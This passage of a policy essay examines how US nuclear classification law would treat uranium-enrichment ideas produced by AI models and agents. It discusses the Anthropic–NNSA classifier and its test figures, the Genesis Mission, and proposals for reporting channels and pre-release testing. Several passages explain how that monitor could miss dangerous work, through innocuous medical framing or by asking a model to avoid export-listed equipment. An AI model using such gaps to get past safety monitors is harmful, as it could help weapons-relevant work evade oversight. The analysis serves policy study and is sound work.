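An open-weight model would therefore remove most of the conditions that helped DOE in 2001. DOE would have no known owner to approach and might have no cooperative government either. The copies that mattered would be on computers DOE could not inspect.

### An agent that files its own results

An autonomous agent causes a different problem, because it may find a secret before any person knows it. Suppose an American company uses an agent to look for cheaper ways to separate medical isotopes. The agent reads thousands of papers, runs simulations and saves its notes. One note describes a variant that would work on uranium, but nobody opens the file for six months.

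The company is the obvious generator, since it chose the subject and ran the agent. But on a strict reading of the law, the note became Restricted Data as soon as the agent saved it. The AEC once applied the doctrine to ideas in the mind of a private citizen at home, but here no citizen has had the idea. The 180 days for reporting may not have started, because no person has discovered the idea or had reason to believe it exists. In that case, nobody would yet have a duty to report the note, even though it was already Restricted Data.

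It might also be hard to say when the secret came into being. Zhang and Henderson raise this question about systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research. An agent that gathers everything published on isotope separation is making a compilation that officials can classify even if each fact in it is public, and any of its drafts might become classifiable before it reached a conclusion. Part 1045 also requires a review of any material that incorporates potentially classified information from published sources, but that review is meant for a person preparing a document, not for software that produces hundreds of files a day.

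If the agent only stores its results, the company can still recover, because the copies are in the company's own storage and perhaps with a cloud provider. Once an employee or an automated check finds the note, the company can report it, and the case becomes similar to the start-up's.

If the company lets the agent post results to a public website, recovering the information is much harder. The company should have obtained DOE's review before releasing potential Restricted Data, but nobody there knew it had any. Within hours, other people may have copied the page and search engines may have indexed it. Developers may later train new models on it. The Secretary could still sign a determination months later, but it would mainly affect law-abiding Americans.

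Prosecutors would also struggle to show that the company had reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States. They would have a better argument here than against the developer of a general-purpose model, because this company chose isotope separation as the subject and let the agent publish without review. Even so, carelessness may not be enough for a conviction.

The ban on delegating the decision would be the hardest rule to apply to an AI system's proposals. A system that found one method might find fifty variants. If they differed enough to count as separate information, classifying each one would require the approval of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The Secretary could sign a determination broad enough to cover all the variants, but this would move DOE away from the "high fences around narrow areas" that the National Research Council recommended and towards closing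 a field of research.

### When others can find the same thing

Secrecy delays others only until a second inventor makes the same discovery. Mark and Scher quote Quist's account of an example from the Second World War. American scientists withheld a measurement which indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. The secret lasted because German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong result and had no published result to correct the error. They turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities.

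AI systems could make this kind of luck rarer. Many people use the same few models, which were trained on much the same literature, so users who ask similar questions may receive similar answers. If both have access to a capable model, a rival no longer needs to be as skilled as the first inventor.

The CRISPR dispute is discouraging for anyone who wants to keep a discovery secret, including a DOE official trying to protect an enrichment process, whoever is right about it. Either the two groups independently reached essentially the same result at about the same time, or something the Copenhagen team had shared in confidence somehow influenced the other group's work. Anthropic's statement about transcripts counts against the second possibility.

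Repeated discovery also weakens the legal case for secrecy. DOE's director of classification applies a credibility test that covers information that is widely known or "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers". If several teams had obtained the same method from ordinary AI models, it would be hard to deny that the method was readily apparent. Credibility is only one factor, and the director could still decide that the danger outweighed it. Officials could check how apparent the method was by putting similar questions to a model on a secure computer, though the result would depend on the quality of their questions.

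The practical problems would grow with each new inventor. In 2001 DOE needed the agreement of two companies that were already partners. With ten independent inventors, it would have to find and persuade all ten, and a single refusal could defeat the effort. Contacting each inventor would also confirm to one more person that the idea was important. Owners would also gain less from accepting secrecy, because classification gives them no exclusive right against someone who finds the same method independently.

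Zhang and Henderson give the older example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information, and they write that the government classified his work. They suggest that if AI systems enable ordinary people to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on measures further downstream. This is persuasive for weapon designs that several countries worked out decades ago, but less so for a new enrichment process that only one model, or one unusually skilled user, can find, because even a year or two of secrecy might then be worth having.

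### How much does an untested idea matter?

An AI system's proposal might be wrong. This happens often even in protein design, where laboratories can check ideas quickly. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded against 14. Only 22 to 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, though this was better than the 10 to 15 per cent in typical projects, and laboratory tests were needed to identify which ones.

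Testing an enrichment process is much harder than proposing one, since it requires specialised equipment, controlled material and experienced engineers. Silex had all three and still took more than 30 years to reach a large pilot demonstration. A government that found an AI's proposal online would still have most of that work to do, and could not be sure that the process would succeed.

Most AI proposals would probably begin as general descriptions, which DOE officials presume to be unclassified. Under DOE's criteria, doubts about whether a method works would also weigh against classification. The case for classifying a detailed design with convincing simulations would be stronger.

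There are two reasons not to dismiss untested ideas. An AI system can easily produce many of them and discard those that fail in simulation, so a state with a good laboratory might receive a short list worth trying. And officials who wait for proof may lose control of the information. In the start-up's case, DOE could wait for test results, because it would know who had copies of the method and could ask them to keep it confidential during the tests. If an agent had already posted the method online, DOE would have to decide before it knew whether the method worked.

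## What is being done about nuclear ideas that AI systems might produce?

Governments and AI companies have mostly worked on stopping AI systems from revealing existing nuclear secrets. They have done much less about systems that might produce new ones, although the US government is now funding AI tools meant to invent ways of processing nuclear material.

### A filter for nuclear conversations

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for American nuclear weapons. A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, and this one is meant to detect conversations with Claude that may be about developing nuclear weapons, without flagging those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the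 aim was to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets.

NNSA had to protect classified data and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so each had information it could not show the other. By Anthropic's account, NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment to see whether it would give dangerous answers. NNSA then compiled a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on prompts it had invented from NNSA's examples. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

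In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the innocent ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were right overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. In real use almost all nuclear conversations are innocent, so it matters a great deal how often the classifier wrongly flags them, and the test is weak evidence about that. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports more than 300 prompts, which would mean roughly 80 were innocent. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of innocent conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 80.

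Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. It caught deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic recognised these as harmless when a second tool summarised several flagged conversations together.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, so that other companies could build similar tools with NNSA. Participation is voluntary for those companies, as it is for Anthropic. By early March 2026 Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Secretary had called the company a "supply chain risk". Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute could affect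 the company's work with the agency. Because the safeguard depends on good relations between the company and the government, a dispute that has little to do with nuclear risk could weaken it.

### Would the filter recognise a new process?

The classifier might catch a new enrichment process if the user makes the purpose obvious. For example, a request for a cheaper way to make weapons-grade uranium reveals the subject, so the classifier can flag the conversation whether or not the process in the answer is new.

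The Texas start-up that wants to make isotopes for hospitals would be much harder to catch. Its questions look like medical ones, which the classifier is meant to ignore. The conversation might not look suspicious until somebody notices that the method should work on uranium, and the engineers might notice this in a meeting rather than while using the model.

Enrichment is also a difficult case because the same process can produce fuel for power stations and material for weapons. Anthropic did not publish NNSA's list, so outsiders cannot tell how the classifier treats a detailed question about enriching reactor fuel. Flagging all such questions would flag many fuel engineers doing their jobs, but ignoring them could let work on a new process pass as civilian.

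The test results do not help much here because the prompts came from NNSA's own examples, so the results measure how well the classifier recognises conversations like those that already worried officials. Anthropic also reported that real conversations were more complex and surprising than its test cases.

Even so, a flag could solve one problem with applying the SILEX rules to AI. A developer's logs may contain a secret that none of its staff has read, and a flag would give someone a reason to look. That person would probably have no access to DOE's classification guides, though, and when Anthropic announced the tool it described no procedure for passing an unfamiliar idea to DOE. The classifier also cannot help with open-weight models, whose users can run them without it.

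### The Genesis Mission

The US government is itself trying to get new nuclear ideas from AI. On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI-driven science. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to build a computing platform on which AI agents test hypotheses and automate research. The Secretary also had to review which federal laboratories could run AI-directed experiments. Such experiments could shorten the slow step between proposing a process and testing it.

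After a year the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It also had 33 official challenges, which the department describes in *Genesis Mission*. None of their titles mentions enrichment, but one challenge is on a related subject. Officials plan an AI workflow that will "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" and give scientists only the best options to review. They hope to cut development from months to days.

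Refining plutonium counts as producing special nuclear material, so the details of each new method would be presumptively Restricted Data, even if the software rejected the method and no scientist read about it. This should cause little trouble inside a weapons laboratory, where staff can run the whole workflow on classified computers and protect everything on them.

Work with private partners could be harder to manage. One Genesis project, Prometheus, brings together 32 partners under Idaho National Laboratory to apply AI to nuclear energy, from plant design to operations. SHINE, a company that plans to recycle used reactor fuel, says it will supply data to Prometheus and receive early access to its tools. DOE has little reason to worry about secrecy in SHINE's case, because the Code of Federal Regulations lists fuel reprocessing technology among subjects presumed unclassified. But a company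 that used similar tools to improve an enrichment process would produce information that DOE presumes to be classified.

The public might not hear about such a case. Part 1045 defines "contractor" broadly enough to include people who receive grants or work under other agreements with the government, so DOE could argue that an enrichment idea from one of the 369 institutions was not privately generated and needed no public notice.

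Trump's order leaves most questions about secrecy to existing law. LawAI, a research institute, notes that the order requires DOE to follow classification rules and vet outside users but cites no particular regulation. The Secretary must also write policies on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments, but the order has no similar instruction about who should check whether such an invention is secret.

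### How DOE treats AI results in its own laboratories

In December 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) adopted a department-wide policy on generative AI, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff who are unsure whether information is classified must consult a classification official before entering it into an AI tool. They are responsible for any output they use, and DOE warns that the tools may produce "controlled information". If this happens, they must follow the department's procedures for a spill, the usual term for protected information on a system not approved for it.

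A spill procedure works when somebody can recognise the information as secret, for example because a classification guide lists it. A new enrichment method would not be in any guide, and a physicist who saw it on the screen might find it interesting without realising it was secret.

The policy also excludes AI used in national security systems, as well as basic and applied research, where a new process is most likely to appear. DOE said the research exclusion was meant to avoid restricting scientific work. Its contractors, who run most of the national laboratories, remain under older rules.

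Guidance for the rest of the government also concentrates on what people put into AI systems. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO 2026), which supervises the handling of national security information, told agencies in March that their staff may not enter classified information into AI systems connected to the internet. It gave no rule for cases where an AI system produces something worth classifying.

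DOE's researchers must therefore rely on Part 1045, which applies the same way whether a person or a program produced the idea. Suppose an AI agent at a national laboratory writes a note about a new way to enrich uranium, and a scientist reads it. The laboratory must protect the note as a working paper. A derivative classifier, an employee trained to apply existing classification guides, must review the note before it leaves the team or once the team has kept it for more than 180 days. Because no guide covers the method, the classifier cannot decide and must refer the question upwards until it reaches DOE's director of classification, who has 90 days to answer.

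This procedure is sensible for one note by one scientist, but an agent that produced many variants could overload it. The 180 days are also a long time if the agent builds on its own notes, because the method could be in hundreds of files by then.

### Asking people to come forward

DOE could issue a modern version of the AEC's 1972 notice, which asked private researchers to report a separation process once they had demonstrated it. The new notice could ask companies that use AI in isotope research to report before any demonstration, and tell them to keep the method out of email and chatbots while they wait for an answer. The Atomic Energy Act already requires a report within 180 days, so the notice would mainly publicize a little-known duty and encourage people to act sooner.

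The best objection is that there is no good point for the duty to begin. Waiting for a demonstration gives copies time to spread, as it did under the 1972 notice. If companies report every idea that looks plausible, DOE will receive many bad ones, since AI systems produce them easily, and an expert will have to examine each. DOE could reduce the problem by asking only for methods that had worked in a serious simulation, but the notice would still miss people who do not realise that their work concerns uranium.

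DOE could also set up a confidential channel for developers to ask about their models. Zhang and Henderson write that private conversations with the government may be enough for a handful of large AI companies, but that smaller ones will need a clear process. Developers can now write to DOE's director of classification, but they can safely do so only in general terms.

Such a channel could give secrets away. If a developer submitted ten ideas and DOE classified one, the developer would learn which of the ten mattered. Developers would also have doubts about using it, because a question about a model's answer might lead to DOE regarding the model itself as classified. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it not to ask.

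Both problems look manageable. DOE could grant clearances to a few of the developer's employees, so that DOE's answers stayed within a small group, and it could promise not to penalise a developer for anything it reported voluntarily. NNSA's work with Anthropic is encouraging because the agency gave a private company useful guidance without revealing the underlying secrets. A confidential channel seems the most useful of the proposals for handling ideas, relative to its cost. It would help the start-up and the company whose agent leaves a secret in its files, but only after somebody had noticed the idea.

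### Testing models before release

Zhang and Henderson also want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets, and to tell developers how to test for them. Developers would then know when to seek a review, and officials would have less room to decide cases arbitrarily.

A precise threshold is hard to publish because listing what a model must not be able to explain would show readers what is secret, but a vague threshold would leave developers guessing. NNSA's list of warning signs is a partial solution, but it is designed to recognise suspicious conversations. To find out whether a model could invent an enrichment process, evaluators would have to test its ability to solve problems. For instance, staff with security clearances could give a model on a secure computer only public information and see how close it came to a process that is still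 classified. A close match would not prove that the model could find an entirely new process, but it would be a good reason for stricter safeguards.

Zhang and Henderson think the federal government should set the rules. They discuss a failed 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties caused with the help of their models, including through nuclear weapons. They suspect that the Atomic Energy Act may already override such state laws, because it has no clause preserving them. If so, states could not easily set their own rules while federal officials delayed.

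Testing open-weight models is most useful before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Zhang and Henderson recommend that government evaluations cover open-weight models that may contain nuclear information, as well as AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research. Mandatory pre-release review would go further and could face the free-speech objections that courts raise to prior restraints.

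The strongest practical objection to an American review is that it would bind only developers within reach of American law, and a student can download a foreign model just as easily. The case for review is therefore strongest when an American open-weight model is clearly more capable than anything already available, and holding one back achieves little once foreign models catch up. The review would also measure only what a model could do when tested, and users might later improve it with further training or better software.

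Some AI safety researchers would restrict AI research itself, as the Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) considers how governments could check compliance with an international agreement that banned some kinds of AI research and monitored others. The paper lists 28 methods, including reviewing papers before publication and placing auditors inside AI companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. The best objection is that small experiments would be hard to detect. Scher cites evidence that about half of the new techniques used in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments needing less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide, and knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. An enrichment secret is easier to control because using it takes a plant. Scher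 answers that many ideas can be shown to work only in large experiments, and that most researchers would stop if the work became a crime. Even if both points are right, they support a ban with inspections better than a classification system, which would leave the research legal and try to keep its results secret.

### Controlling equipment and material

For enrichment, the downstream measures that Zhang and Henderson suggest would mean controlling lasers and other specialised equipment, and keeping track of uranium. Equipment controls seem to have hampered Iran's laser programme. They can also reach the student with a downloaded model, who is beyond the reach of American classification rules.

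But officials write export-control lists around the processes they know, so the lists have much the same weakness as NNSA's warning signs. An AI system might propose a method that uses ordinary industrial equipment, or a user might ask it to avoid anything on the lists. Officials could add the equipment once they learned of the method, which is one reason to also want a reporting channel.

Every enrichment process needs uranium, so inspectors who account for a country's uranium can notice that some is missing without understanding how anyone might enrich it. The main objection to relying on this accounting is that governments have enriched uranium in secret before, and a country with its own mines could try to leave some of its uranium undeclared.

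DOE also hopes AI will help find hidden nuclear weapons work. One of the Genesis challenges is to build models that do this by combining satellite images, environmental measurements and intelligence reports. Officials expect detection to get harder as civilian nuclear power grows, because there will be more innocent activity to distinguish from suspicious activity. The models would also learn mostly from known kinds of plant, and a small plant using a new process might not resemble any of them.
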